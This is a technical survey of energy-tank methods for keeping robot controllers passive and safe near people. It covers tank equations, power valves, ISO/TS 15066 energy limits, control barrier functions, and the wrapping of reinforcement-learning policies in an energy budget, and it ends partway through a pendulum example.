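
### The tank equations and their proof

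A tank consists of one number z and the energy T = ½z². Let F now be the force that the controller commands and v the velocity of the point where it acts. The program joins the tank to the robot through a gearing of ratio F/z:

- force on the robot = (F/z)·z = F
- rate of change of z = −(F/z)·v

The first line gives the robot exactly the commanded force. The second line makes the tank's energy T change at the rate z·ż = −F·v. The tank therefore loses the energy that the motors deliver to the robot, and it gains energy when the motors resist a motion.

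The robot's mechanics are passive, so their stored energy H rises no faster than F·v + F_ext·v. Adding the rate for the tank cancels F·v and leaves

d(H + T)/dt ≤ F_ext·v.

This is the passivity inequality at the port where the robot meets its environment, with H + T as the storage function. The command F no longer appears, so the proof holds for any controller, as it did for the hoist. The gearing is the same as in Stramigioli's converse, but here the energy store is part of the controller, and any net energy that the command adds to the robot comes out of that store.

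A passive controller never empties the tank if the tank starts with at least the controller's stored energy above the tank's minimum. *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications* (Benzi and Secchi, 2021) cites this result for passive behaviours in general.

### When the tank runs out

The ratio F/z grows without limit as z approaches zero, and an empty tank cannot supply any force. The program therefore keeps a small reserve ε and multiplies the command by a factor α:

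- α = 1 if T is at least ε, or if T is below ε and the command would raise it
- α = 0 if T is below ε and the command would not raise it

Commands that brake the robot still pass. The program has to test the original command, not the reduced one. Cufino and colleagues explain that a test on the reduced command would show no power leaving the tank, so the program would switch the full command back on.

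Califano and colleagues illustrate tank depletion with a mass that starts from rest under a constant force. For a mass of 1 kg, a force of 1 N and a tank of 1 J, the velocity after t seconds is t metres per second and the tank holds 1 − t²/2 joules. The tank is empty after √2 (about 1.41) seconds, when the mass has travelled 1 m. Doubling the force would halve both the time and the distance. In both cases all the tank's energy becomes kinetic, so the mass reaches 1.41 m/s and coasts at that speed after the force stops.

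A 2018 paper proposed a tank with energy T = e^z to avoid the cut-off. The ratio becomes F/e^z, and e^z is never zero. Califano and colleagues show that this only hides the problem, because the tank must still lose the energy the mass gains. Its energy is again 1 − t²/2, so z = ln(1 − t²/2), which falls to minus infinity at 1.41 s. Using e^z only relabels the energy levels, so the program still needs the rule for α. The exponential tank also has no state of lowest energy, so the combined energy H + T can't serve as a Lyapunov function for the resting state.

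The rule can make the command chatter, switching rapidly on and off. Near the reserve, a moment of braking lifts the level just above ε, the full command returns for one sample and drains the tank, and the rule cuts the command again. Many designs therefore fade the command out. In the mass example, α could fall in proportion to the level once less than 0.2 J remains. The tank would then lose about two thirds of its remaining energy every 0.15 s and never quite empty. The proof still applies because it holds for any command, including α·F, but the command weakens while there is still energy in the tank. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) applies the idea to a robot that presses with a set force. The controller's tank has two chambers, one for the pressing task and one that absorbs energy from non-passive interaction. When either runs low, the controller phases out the set force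 but keeps its impedance control.

Benzi and Secchi replace the on-off factor with an optimiser that looks for the permitted motion closest to the desired one. Their robot measures the contact force and responds with a velocity, which is called admittance control, and their tank tracks the energy exchanged with the environment. Suppose the hand should push at 0.1 m/s against a resistance of 20 N, and the tank has 1 mJ left above its reserve. Over a 1 ms sample, that energy allows at most 0.05 m/s, so the optimiser halves the speed instead of stopping the robot. If the hand is also sliding sideways, only the velocity component against the resistance has to shrink.

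The choice of port affects when a tank drains. Movement through empty air uses no energy from this tank, because there is no contact force. The tank in the mass example meters the motor force, so it drains whenever the robot speeds up.

### What the arm loses when its stiffness falls back

Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, extend the 2013 method to admittance control with changing mass and damping as well as stiffness. They split the stiffness into a constant part and a variable part. The constant part acts as a passive spring, so the tank only has to supply energy for the extra force from the variable part. When the tank falls to its reserve, the program drops the variable part, and the arm continues as a softer spring.

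With this split, the tank loses energy when the hand moves, not when the stiffness rises. In the earlier example, the program adds 1,000 N/m of variable stiffness at a displacement of 2 cm. The extra force does 0.2 J of work as the hand returns to the target, and the tank supplies this energy. With only 0.1 J above the reserve, the extra stiffness would cut out when the hand is still 1.4 cm from the target, and the force would drop from 21 N to 7 N in a single sample.

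A robot guide dog with variable stiffness avoids such a jump. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) describes a program that first calculates what the next tank level would be. If that level is too low, the program holds the stiffness constant and then adds only the energy that damping has absorbed to the tank. Holding the stiffness is enough because a spring is passive at any constant stiffness.

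Ferraguti and colleagues tested their design by inserting a needle into an artificial abdomen with a gelatin skin. The arm had a constant stiffness of 10 N/m and a variable part of at most 250 N/m. The tank's reserve was 0.1 J, and its level stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16 J during the insertion, falling when the stiffness jumped and rising when the needle broke the skin. The needle stayed within 1.1 mm of its planned path, so the extra force did little work and the tank's level never fell to the reserve. The experiment therefore shows stable stiffness changes but does not test the fallback.

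Their proof also has two limits:

- It treats the robot as following the virtual mass, spring and damper exactly. The actual robot has a separate motion controller, whose errors the tank does not count.
- It measures velocity relative to the target. When the target moves into tissue at 1 cm/s against a steady resistance of 2 N, the arm delivers 20 mW that never passes through the tank.

The second limit matters for learned policies that output moving targets. The camera-steered system mentioned above, from *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, draws energy from the tank to cover both the size and the direction of the added stiffness. Energy that the policy adds by moving its target would need to be tracked separately.

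*Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026) tests the 2013 tank with a stiffness that rises and falls in pulses. The tank did not refill enough between pulses, and after about 15 seconds its level was too low to support another increase, so the arm became softer than planned. The paper's own method adjusts the virtual mass to compensate for the energy that stiffening adds, and it followed the whole profile without a tank. The comparison depends partly on the tank's settings, since a tank with more initial energy would have lasted longer.

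### Refilling the tank and capping its level

A tank with no income would run down during any long task in which the stiffness keeps changing. Ferraguti and colleagues refill it with the energy that the arm's virtual damper absorbs. If σ is 1 while the tank is filling and 0 when it is full, the total energy of the arm and the tank changes at the rate

F_ext·v − (1 − σ)·d·v².

The second term is never positive, so the arm stays passive in both cases. With their damping of 50 N·s/m, a hand moving at 0.1 m/s dissipates 0.5 W, so the tank takes 0.4 s to collect the 0.2 J for the stiffness change. The program can temporarily raise the damping to fill the tank faster, but this makes the arm sluggish. Refilling also uses up the safety margin that damping normally provides. While σ is 1, the combined store loses no energy, so this proof no longer gives the earlier bound on the response to a persistent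 push, which required dissipation.

The controller in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) has no energy tank. The power that the damper is absorbing at each moment limits how fast the stiffness can rise. With 0.5 W of damping power and a displacement of 2 cm, the stiffness can rise by 2,500 N/m per second, so the step from 500 to 1,500 N/m again takes 0.4 s. But when the hand is displaced and at rest, the damper absorbs no power, so the stiffness can't rise until the hand moves or the displacement disappears. A tank lets the arm stiffen while it is holding still, using energy from earlier movement. Mühlbauer and colleagues accept the restriction because, with fixed targets, only the user can then add power, which keeps the robot predictable.

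The stored energy needs an upper limit too. Damping at half a watt for one minute adds 30 J to the tank, enough to accelerate a 10 kg arm from rest to about 2.4 m/s. Ferraguti and colleagues warn that an uncapped tank can permit behaviour that is unstable in practice, although the system is still formally passive. The passivity observer has the same weakness when a long, harmless contact builds up a surplus of dissipated energy. The usual solution is to discard incoming energy once the tank reaches a set level.

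The cap on the tank's energy protects only if it is close to what the task needs. In the needle test the cap was 10 J, about sixty times the highest level the tank reached. If the cap is too low and a virtual spring draws its force from the tank, the energy from compressing the spring can overflow, and the tank may not hold enough for the spring to push back. A cap on the level also doesn't limit how fast energy leaves the tank, so a separate power limit is needed.

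### How a tank differs from an observer

The tank and the passivity observer track almost the same energy balance. An observer whose sum started at 1 J instead of zero would allow the same net energy output as a 1 J tank with no reserve or refilling. The observer detects a deficit and its damper then removes it, while the tank prevents a deficit by reducing or withholding the command.

Unlike damping, withholding a command works at any speed and never needs more force than the controller was already using. But it can't slow a moving robot, so the 1 kg mass keeps coasting at 1.41 m/s.

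The two also differ when a robot moves in more than one direction. Suppose a hand presses down on a table with 10 N while the controller drags it sideways. The downward force does no work, because the hand does not move downwards. A damping force opposes only the sideways motion, whereas the basic tank rule sets the whole command to zero, including the downward force. Benzi and Secchi's optimiser reduces this loss of force.

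Mühlbauer and colleagues argue that damping out excess energy at every step risks jittery forces if the correction changes the force, and position drift if it changes the velocity. A tank avoids frequent corrections while it has energy, but the correction can be abrupt when the tank runs out.

### Who sets the budget

The designer chooses the tank's initial level, reserve and cap, which the tank equations don't determine. Cufino and colleagues chose theirs by trial for a robot that pushes a rack of test tubes across a table while people may get in its way. They wanted the tank to stay above its reserve under ordinary friction but to empty quickly when someone blocked the rack. The tank started at 5 mJ and had a reserve of 1.5 mJ and a cap of 6 mJ.

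When a person held the rack during a straight push, the tank reached its reserve after 0.2 s and the robot stopped increasing its push. On a curved path this took about 0.5 s. In both tests the robot resumed within 0.1 s of the person letting go. In a simulation without the tank, the pushing force kept growing until the obstacle disappeared. Because its energy budget is so small, the tank acts as a detector of interference.

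However, the guarantee is weaker than the equations imply because the robot calculates the energy from a predicted pushing force. A sensor at the tool would measure the combined force of the person and the robot.

Larger tasks need a larger energy budget, and estimating its size is a separate problem. A needle insertion takes a finite amount of work, so a single initial budget can be enough. Walking has no such limit, because a robot loses energy at every footfall and on level ground its motors have to replace it. Duindam and Stramigioli (2005), in *Port-Based Control of a Compass-Gait Bipedal Robot*, used their energy-routing method to make a simulated two-legged walker more robust to uneven ground. But routing moves energy from one motion to another and cannot replace what the impacts remove.

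Califano and colleagues therefore describe a supervisor, a higher-level program that adds energy to the tank as the task requires. It sets how much energy the tank starts with and when to add more, and they expect designers to work out these rules case by case. For example, if a walking robot loses 5 J at each step and takes two steps per second, a tank with 100 J of usable energy lasts ten seconds. After that, the supervisor has to supply 10 W on average for as long as the robot walks.

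With these grants, the proof guarantees passivity only between one grant and the next, when the environment can extract no more than the energy already present. Over the whole walk, the limit is the initial energy plus everything the supervisor has granted, which grows without end. An environment like the one in Stramigioli's converse could collect 10 W indefinitely if the supervisor kept granting it.

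A rule that grants energy only after the robot completes a normal step would make this harder, but the protection would then depend on how well the supervisor detects a normal step. Califano and colleagues conclude that designers should use tanks to observe energy and power, not apply them blindly to make every controller passive.

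## Limits on energy and power for a robot arm working near people

An energy tank can meet every condition of its passivity proof and still let the arm hit a person dangerously hard. Suppose the tank holds 10 J and the arm's effective mass, the mass a person would feel in a collision, is 2 kg. If all the energy goes into motion, the hand reaches about 3.2 m/s. The proof doesn't limit how quickly this happens either. A 5 N push takes 1.3 s and 2 m to reach that speed, and a 100 N push takes 63 ms and 10 cm. Both use 10 J, so the tank allows both. Califano and colleagues warn that tanks holding a lot of energy can cause such dangerous "power ejections".

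Engineers have responded by adding further limits to the tank, and some of them now ask whether the passivity proof is still worth having.

### A valve on the tank

Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin (2018), in *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks*, proposed valves that regulate the power leaving the tank. Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions*, give a form of the valve that multiplies the command by P_max/(F·v) whenever the outgoing power F·v exceeds the limit P_max. With a limit of 5 W, a 100 N command on a hand moving at 0.5 m/s would draw 50 W, so the valve cuts the force to 10 N. A 10 J tank now takes at least 2 s to empty. In the first 0.2 s the hand can gain at most 1 J, enough to bring a 2 kg mass from rest to 1 m/s, so there is some time for a camera or force sensor to detect a person.

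When several parts of a controller draw on one tank, valves can also divide the power among them, giving priority to the more important task. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) uses valves on a flying robot that pushes moving objects. The valves reduce the non-passive commands as the tank drains and stop them when the tank reaches its minimum energy.

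Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of safety limits, that a power limit makes the size of the energy budget less critical. In *Power Flow Regulation, Adaptation, and Learning for Intrinsically Robust Virtual Energy Tanks*, Shahriari's group let the power limits adapt through repeated trials.

The valve does not limit the force of a stationary hand, however. If the hand traps a finger against a table and presses with 200 N, it does no work once it stops moving. The power is then zero, so neither the valve nor the tank reacts, and the arm needs a separate limit on force.

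### A tank that bounds kinetic energy

In a collision the arm releases energy it already has, and a valve on the motors cannot slow that release. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, limits how much energy such a collision may transfer to the body. The limits come from studies of pain. According to the 2026 review, researchers at the University of Mainz measured the force or pressure at which pain begins at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. A 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main industrial robot standard, adopted the contact limits unchanged.

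The specification treats body tissue as a spring. If a body part has stiffness k and can bear a force f, it can absorb

E_max = f²/(2k).

For the chest, f is 140 N and k is 25 N/mm, which gives an energy of 0.39 J. Contacts shorter than half a second may generally reach at least twice that force, and therefore four times the energy, about 1.6 J.

To turn this into a speed limit, the specification models the collision as two masses, m_R for the robot and m_H for the body part, with the spring between them. The energy that goes into the spring is ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H), so the highest safe speed is f/√(μk). *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) argues that this makes robots needlessly slow, partly because the specification takes m_R as half the arm's moving mass plus its load, whatever the arm's posture.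 The paper instead builds the energy limit directly into an energy tank.

Their tank starts at the level

T(0) = H̄ − H(0) + ε,

where H̄ is the kinetic energy limit, H(0) the arm's initial kinetic energy and ε the tank's reserve. In free motion, all the energy that leaves the tank becomes kinetic energy, so H + T stays constant. Since T never falls below ε, H never rises above H̄. The program needs only the commanded force and the measured velocity, not the arm's inertia. To change the limit when a different body part comes closest, the program moves the reserve, which frees or locks up part of the stored energy.

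Someone who pushes the arm adds kinetic energy that did not come from the tank. Benzi and colleagues subtract that energy from the tank, so the controller has less to use. When the tank is at its reserve, a variable damper removes energy as fast as the push adds it. If a collision slows the arm, the program adds the lost energy to the tank, and the arm can speed up again.

Under this last rule, the arm can never exceed its kinetic energy limit, but it can give out unlimited energy over time. When it pushes a box across a table at constant speed, for example, the motors' work leaves the tank, but the box's resistance puts the same amount back, so the level never falls and the arm can keep pushing indefinitely. Passivity would require H + T to fall whenever the arm does net work on its surroundings, but in this design it stays constant. Benzi and colleagues nevertheless present the design as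 passive in contact too.

They tested the tank only in simulation, on a model of the seven-jointed KUKA LWR 4+ arm moving between two poses. The tank started at 5.0 J. When the chest was the nearest body part, the limit on the arm's kinetic energy was 1.6 J and the reserve was 3.4 J. When the shoulders became the nearest, the limit rose to 2.5 J and the program lowered the reserve to 2.5 J. The arm's kinetic energy stayed within both limits, although the arm sometimes moved faster than the speeds calculated from the specification, 0.29 m/s for the chest and 0.37 m/s for the shoulders.

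At least part of that gain in speed comes from comparing limits that assume different forces. The 1.6 J limit corresponds to a force of 280 N on the chest, but the 0.29 m/s limit corresponds to 140 N. At 280 N the speed limit would have been 0.58 m/s. The shoulder figures show the same fourfold gap in energy.

This affects the simulation's other finding less. After 7.5 s the arm slowed to below 0.37 m/s because its posture and the motion of its joints had already brought its kinetic energy to 2.5 J. A limit on hand speed alone would not have accounted for this energy.

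The test also only relaxed the limit. If the nearest body part had changed from the shoulders to the chest while the arm carried 2.5 J, the tank would have been 0.9 J below its new reserve. Scaling down the controller's command cannot remove that energy, so the arm would have to brake. Benzi and colleagues leave a safety proof for such changes, and tests on a real arm, to future work. On a real arm, joint friction would turn tank energy into heat that the program doesn't return.

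Zanella and colleagues argue in their review that requiring the arm's whole kinetic energy to stay below E_max wrongly assumes that the person cannot recoil. When the body part can move, the arm may safely carry (m_R + m_H)/m_H times as much energy. For a 12 kg robot, this factor is 1.3 for a 40 kg chest and 7 for a forearm, to which the specification assigns 2 kg. They also reject the common complaint, which Benzi and colleagues repeat, that the ISO formula is too strict because it assumes a collision with no bounce. The force on the tissue peaks at maximum compression, before any bounce begins, so the bounce does not affect the peak force.

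### The passive command closest to the desired one

The optimiser that Benzi and Secchi use in place of the on-off rule is based on a problem that Secchi and Ferraguti formulated in 2019. For a robot that takes force commands, with a sample time Δt, the program solves at every sample:

- minimise ‖F − F_des‖²
- subject to T − F·v·Δt ≥ ε

F_des is the force that the controller wants and F the force that the motors will produce. The constraint is linear in F, so the problem has a single solution that a computer finds quickly. If F_des satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the solution is

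F = F_des − c·v, with c = [F_des·v − (T − ε)/Δt]/‖v‖².

The term c·v is a damping force. Its coefficient c is the one Hannaford and Ryu's passivity controller uses on the haptic handle, except that T − ε replaces the observer's sum. Their damper therefore also gives the passive command closest to the original, changing only the part of the force along the motion.

On an industrial path, changing the direction of the force may be worse than weakening it. Benzi and colleagues' ISO tank therefore only scales the commanded force, F = α·F_des. This keeps the direction but, like the on-off rule, also weakens forces that use no energy.

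"Closest" here refers to a single sample. The optimiser doesn't account for what the task will need later, so it can let the controller use the last of the tank's energy on an unimportant movement and then weaken a more important one. Benzi and Secchi list predicting the tank's energy as future work.

### Tanks compared with control barrier functions

A tank has no information about where the arm is. To keep the arm out of certain positions or speeds, engineers often use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the permitted set of states and zero at its edge. At each sample an optimiser finds the command closest to the desired one that satisfies

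dh/dt ≥ −γ·h,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and the condition has little effect. As the state approaches the edge, h can shrink only ever more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

To limit kinetic energy K to 1.6 J, one can set h = 1.6 − K. With γ = 10 per second and no outside force, the condition becomes F·v ≤ 10·(1.6 − K). At 1.5 J, the motors may add at most 1 W. If someone's push has raised K to 1.8 J, the motors must remove at least 2 W, while an ordinary tank at its reserve would only stop the motors from adding energy and let the arm coast. But computing K requires the arm's inertia, which the tank doesn't need.

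A barrier on kinetic energy changes the command only by adding damping, so it cannot make a passive controller active. Logmans (2024) tested such a barrier on a seven-jointed Franka arm in the master's thesis *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*. However, if a barrier on position requires a minimum distance and a person walks towards a stationary arm, the motors have to supply energy to move the arm away. *The effect of control barrier functions on energy transfers* (2024) gives a systematic way to work out how a barrier changes a system's energy balance.

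A tank limits the net energy that an unknown environment can extract, but the arm may use that energy anywhere and at any speed the budget allows. A barrier keeps the arm's state within the permitted set if the model is accurate and outside forces are accounted for, but it doesn't in general guarantee stable contact.

Benzi and Secchi combined barrier constraints and an energy tank constraint in one optimisation problem and ran it on a UR10e, a commercial arm. One barrier kept the hand about 0.25 m from a moving obstacle, others kept the joints within their range, and the tank constraint kept contact passive. If constraints conflict, the optimisation can relax the barriers, including the one on distance to the obstacle, but not the passivity constraint, because Benzi and Secchi consider stable contact the top priority.

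Other researchers use a barrier to enforce passivity itself. A program in *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) does this on each robot without a tank, as long as the command can affect the robot's energy at that moment. This requires an arm to be moving, as a damper does. Capelli, Secchi and Sabattini use a barrier with a tank in *Passivity and Control Barrier Functions* (2022), so that the program changes the desired behaviour as little as possible while keeping the system passive. They tested it on a variable spring and on a group of robots, in simulation and in experiments.

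A barrier on the tank's level, h = T − ε, gives the condition F·v ≤ γ·(T − ε). With γ = 5 per second, the controller may draw up to 5 W when 1 J is left above the reserve and 0.5 W when 0.1 J is left. This also fades the command out as the tank empties, but the limit rises with the stored energy, so a full tank with 10 J above the reserve would allow 50 W.

Michel and colleagues add a fixed power limit. Their tank has a level s and a flow ṡ, and the flow follows the power u that the program lets in, with a short delay:

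s̈ = k_f·(u − ṡ).

When the controller draws energy, u and ṡ are negative. At each sample an optimiser chooses the u closest to the controller's desired value, while one barrier keeps s above ε and another keeps ṡ above −P_max. The program then scales the force to match u. Because ṡ lags u, the energy left in the tank is s + ṡ/k_f, which can be lower than s. It stays positive as long as k_f > P_max/ε. With k_f at 100 per second, as Michel and colleagues recommend, and a reserve ε of 0.1 J, P_max must be below 10 W.

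This tank was tested on a KUKA arm in tasks with variable stiffness, force control and limited kinetic energy. According to the 2026 review, the tank sets a minimum level and a maximum power, but its designer still can't set an explicit upper limit on energy. This makes it hard to check the arm against ISO/TS 15066.

### Whether robots should be passive at all

Stefano Stramigioli, who proved the converse theorem, has given the main argument for requiring passivity even when energy, power and position limits are available. Califano and colleagues, who include Stramigioli, call the requirement "passivity as must". The argument is that a robot will touch things whose behaviour its designer doesn't know, and a stability proof based on a wrong model of them guarantees nothing. On this view, even treating the environment as linear is a mistake. By the converse theorem, a robot that isn't passive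 can be made unstable by some passive environment, so designers who drop the requirement have to rely on their robot never meeting such an environment.

*Lossless optimal transient control for rigid bodies in 3D space* (2024) makes a narrower claim, that passivity is necessary for a robust form of stability when outside interactions act through the port. The theorem doesn't show that passivity is necessary for safety or for doing the task.

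Califano and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that it should decide a design. They question whether the distinction between passive and active environments matters for a particular task. A person guiding the arm may be active, a case that the theorem leaves out. Passivity also doesn't measure performance, since a robot that never moves is passive. According to *Optimal Energy Shaping via Neural Approximators* (2021), the claim that passivity reduces performance is much debated. The claim arose because designers chose overly cautious settings to make the robot passive, without optimising for the task. This fault in the design method might be avoidable.

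Califano and colleagues' sharpest objection concerns safety programs. A program that changes a passive controller's behaviour when a person comes near can break passivity, and the designer may add a tank to restore it. They ask why one should use a tank to passivise a command that is already designed to be safe. The tank can even interfere with that command. An arm needs energy to pull back from an approaching person, and a tank that meters the motors' energy would block the retreat once it had reached its reserve. A tank can also interfere during contact. In one of Benzi and Secchi's tests, the arm pushed back against an operator who was steering it towards an obstacle. When the tank neared its reserve, the program replaced this warning force with a passive approximation.

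One argument for the tank is that a safety program covers only the hazards its designer listed. An arm that respects every speed limit can still start to hammer against a hard surface, as the remote arm in the steel wall test did at 120 mm/s, and passivity rules out this failure. Shahriari and colleagues' valves might also solve the retreat problem by reserving some of the tank's energy for safety movements.

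A compromise is to require passivity only when the robot's kinetic energy is above a threshold, as in *Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026). Below the threshold, the controller may inject energy to keep the task going. An environment that keeps slowing the robot down can therefore extract energy from it indefinitely, which is impossible with a passive robot. But the controller cannot keep adding energy to a robot that is already moving fast.

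Stramigioli also co-wrote the 2026 review, which keeps passivity as the condition for stable contact with unknown environments but calls the belief that passivity equals safety a misconception. The review concludes that a limit on energy is not enough without a limit on power, and that the methods combining the two still have shortcomings. Even a correct energy limit is only a rough guide to pain, because the same energy hurts far more when delivered through a needle than through a foam ball.

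Safety limits slow a robot arm, and how much depends mostly on the information its controller has about the person. Zanella and colleagues calculated the limits for a Franka arm with no load. The arm may move at about 1.5 m/s on average if the controller has its effective mass in each posture and can rule out hitting anything but a chest that is free to recoil. The limit drops to 0.10 m/s if the controller uses the ISO estimate of the arm's mass and has to assume that the arm could hit a clamped face. An energy tank can enforce either limit, but it needs cameras or other sensors to determine which one applies.

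## A door-opening policy wrapped after training and a pendulum policy trained inside a tank

The tanks described so far held energy for springs, dampers and planned forces, whose designers could work out roughly how much energy a task would take. Designers can't get that estimate from a neural network's weights. In their 2023 paper on learned policies, Zanella and colleagues ran the network, added up the energy it used, and set the total as the energy budget. They also trained a network with the tank already in place.

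The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in a journal in March 2024. It is an early combination of energy tanks with reinforcement learning, and all its results come from simulation. *Dynamic energy budgeting and behavioural shaping along complex task execution in robotics*, a 2021 master's project at the University of Twente, had already explored reinforcement learning for energy budgeting. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to tune passive controllers of a fixed form, whereas a tank works with any policy that needs a finite amount of energy.

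In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Training runs over many episodes. Each episode starts afresh and ends after a set number of steps or when a stopping condition occurs.

### What each step costs

The tank uses the same measurement as the hoist, extended to several joints. Write e_k for the tank's level at step k, w_k for the joint torques that the motors hold during the step, and q_k for the joint angles at its start. The motors then deliver the energy

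w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k),

which is each joint's torque times the angle it turns, summed over the joints. A single joint that turns 0.02 radians under 5 N·m costs 0.1 J. As on the hoist, the result is exact only if the torques stay constant during the step.

The policies in these experiments act every 20 ms. The door-opening policy outputs target joint speeds, and an inner controller makes each torque proportional to the difference between the target and actual speed. If the inner controller recalculates the torques within those 20 ms, the tank has to be updated just as often, or its energy figure becomes an approximation.

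Zanella and colleagues' tank also never refills. It loses w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k) when this is positive and nothing when it is negative. They argue that many machines cannot recover the energy their motors absorb. The rule also makes the task energy easy to calculate, because the total spent never falls and so its value at the end of the task is the task energy.

For repetitive tasks, however, a tank that doesn't refill needs more initial energy. Suppose a joint lifts a load ten times, using 5 J per lift and recovering 5 J each time it lowers the load. A tank that refills needs 5 J at the start, while one that doesn't needs 50 J. Without a power limit, the policy could release all 50 J in the first second.

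### The sampled theorem

Let E_k be the robot's mechanical energy at step k, F the force from the environment and v the velocity of the hand. The theorem states that in every step

(E_{k+1} + e_{k+1}) − (E_k + e_k) ≤ ∫ F·v dt,

with the integral running over the step. The robot and its tank together gain no more energy than the environment supplies.

The inequality follows from adding the changes in the robot's and the tank's energy during one step. The robot's energy changes by the motors' work w_k·(q_{k+1} − q_k), plus the environment's contribution ∫F·v dt, minus the energy R that friction removes. If the motors' work is positive, the tank loses the same amount, so the total change is ∫F·v dt − R. If the motors' work is negative, the tank stays level, so the total change is ∫F·v dt − R plus that negative work. Since R is never negative, the inequality holds in both cases. The energy the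 motors absorb when braking counts as dissipated, like energy lost to friction, which gives the robot a larger passivity margin than a refilling tank would.

### Can one step overdraw the tank?

This inequality alone doesn't guarantee passivity, because a storage function must never be negative and the tank's level can be. The program checks the level before each step but calculates the energy used only afterwards, from the new joint angles. Suppose the tank holds 0.15 J, its reserve ε is 0.1 J, and the policy commands 10 N·m on a joint turning at 2 radians per second. The program allows the command because the level is above the reserve. In 20 ms the joint turns 0.04 radians and uses 0.4 J, which leaves the tank at −0.25 J.

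The tank can be overdrawn only once, because the program then sets the torque to zero and the tank never refills. If no single step can drain more than δ, the level never falls below ε − δ, so a reserve ε of at least δ keeps it from going negative. With a smaller reserve the robot is still passive, but the environment can extract up to δ − ε more energy than the robot and its tank held at the start.

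Zanella and colleagues describe ε only as a small positive level. For the joint in this example, δ is 0.4 J at 50 updates per second and 0.02 J at 1,000. An outside push in the direction of the torque can also speed up the joint and increase the energy the step uses, so δ has a fixed value only if the joint's speed is limited.

Later designs estimate how much energy a command will use before applying it. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, scale the command down if, at the current speed, it would use more energy than the tank holds. In the example, this would multiply the torque by 0.15/0.4, giving 3.75 N·m. *LocoPilot* (2026), a remote-control system that feeds forces back to its operator, also scales the torque when the next interval would use more energy than the tank holds. An estimate from the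 current speed can still be too low if the joint speeds up during the step. If the average speed were 10% higher than estimated, Huang and colleagues' scaled command would use 0.015 J more than the tank holds.

### Wrapping a policy that someone else trained

The door-opening policy came from robosuite, a simulation package for robot learning whose developers publish benchmark results and trained policies. They consider door opening one of their easiest tasks. The policy receives physical states, such as positions, and no camera images. In Zanella and colleagues' experiment, it controls a simulated seven-joint Franka Panda arm that must turn the handle and open a door whose location changes randomly between episodes.

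To find the energy budget, they

1. ran the policy without a tank for 100 episodes and added up the energy spent in each;
2. took the largest of the 100 totals as the task energy e*;
3. started the tank at e* and ran the policy again with the wrapper on.

The policy performs exactly as before in any episode that stays within its budget. The wrapper needs access to the torques and joint angles but no retraining.

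The largest of the 100 totals, e*, is an estimate, so a later episode can exceed it. If the next episode takes place under the same conditions, each of the 101 episodes is equally likely to use the most energy. A tank holding exactly e* would then have a 1/101 chance, about 1%, of cutting the new episode short. In 1,000 door openings, about ten would stop with nothing wrong. Zanella and colleagues recommend starting slightly above e*, which lowers this number. The starting level also has to include the reserve ε, because the program cuts the torque when the tank falls to that level, not when it is empty.

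If a stiffer hinge adds 2 N·m of friction, opening the door by a quarter turn takes 3.1 J more, and the tank might stop a policy that could have opened the door without the energy limit. *Tactile-Morph Skills* (2024) points out that a constant starting level needs new tuning for each task, surface material and shape, and instead trains a network to estimate the task energy. A bad estimate would not break the passivity proof, which holds for any finite budget, but it could stop the task early or leave the tank with too much energy.

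### An external force, and depletion as an alarm

Zanella and colleagues then applied an external force field to the arm, strong enough to empty a tank that started at e*. Without the tank, the energy spent kept growing. They describe it as unbounded, although a finite simulation can show only that it was still rising when the run ended. With the tank, the energy spent stopped growing near the budget.

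They report the energy spent but not whether the door opened. Because they chose a force that would empty the tank, the test shows that the cut-off works but not how small a disturbance it would detect.

They also propose using depletion as an alarm. The energy budget comes from normal runs, so an empty tank suggests that something unusual has happened. If the budget were arbitrary, depletion might only mean that the designer had set it too low.

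How soon the alarm goes off depends on how much normal runs vary. If they use between 2 J and 5 J, the tank starts at 5 J, and a disturbance during a 2 J run can use another 3 J before the tank runs out. Some faults, such as pressing against a jammed door that doesn't move, draw no energy from the tank and never set off the alarm.

### What zero torque means for a real arm

When the tank runs out, the rule sets every joint torque to zero. If the torque that holds the arm up against gravity also passes through the tank, a real arm would fall. A 10 kg arm dropping 30 cm releases about 29 J. The passivity proof still holds because the arm already had that energy when it was raised.

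Designers can avoid this by running gravity compensation outside the tank. This doesn't break passivity if the model of the arm's weight is accurate, because the motors absorb as much energy on the way down as they supplied on the way up. The arm then floats, or coasts if it was already moving.

For training on a physical robot, Zanella and colleagues suggest braking the joints instead. Brakes only remove energy, so they fit the passivity proof, and they also stop the arm. But a braked arm does not yield, which is a problem if it has trapped someone's hand against the door.

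### Training with the tank switched on

An untrained agent explores with more or less random actions, which on a real robot could put a lot of energy into whatever it touches. A tank that is active during training limits that energy in every episode. Zanella and colleagues also expected the agent to adapt to its energy budget, so that the policy and its task energy would develop together.

They tested this on a simulated rod that hangs from a motorised pivot. The agent has to swing the rod up and balance it there. It observes the rod's angle β, as a sine and a cosine, and its speed β̇, and chooses the motor torque τ. Its reward at each step is

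r = 1 / (1 + |sin β − 1| + 0.1·|tanh β̇| + 0.01·|τ|).

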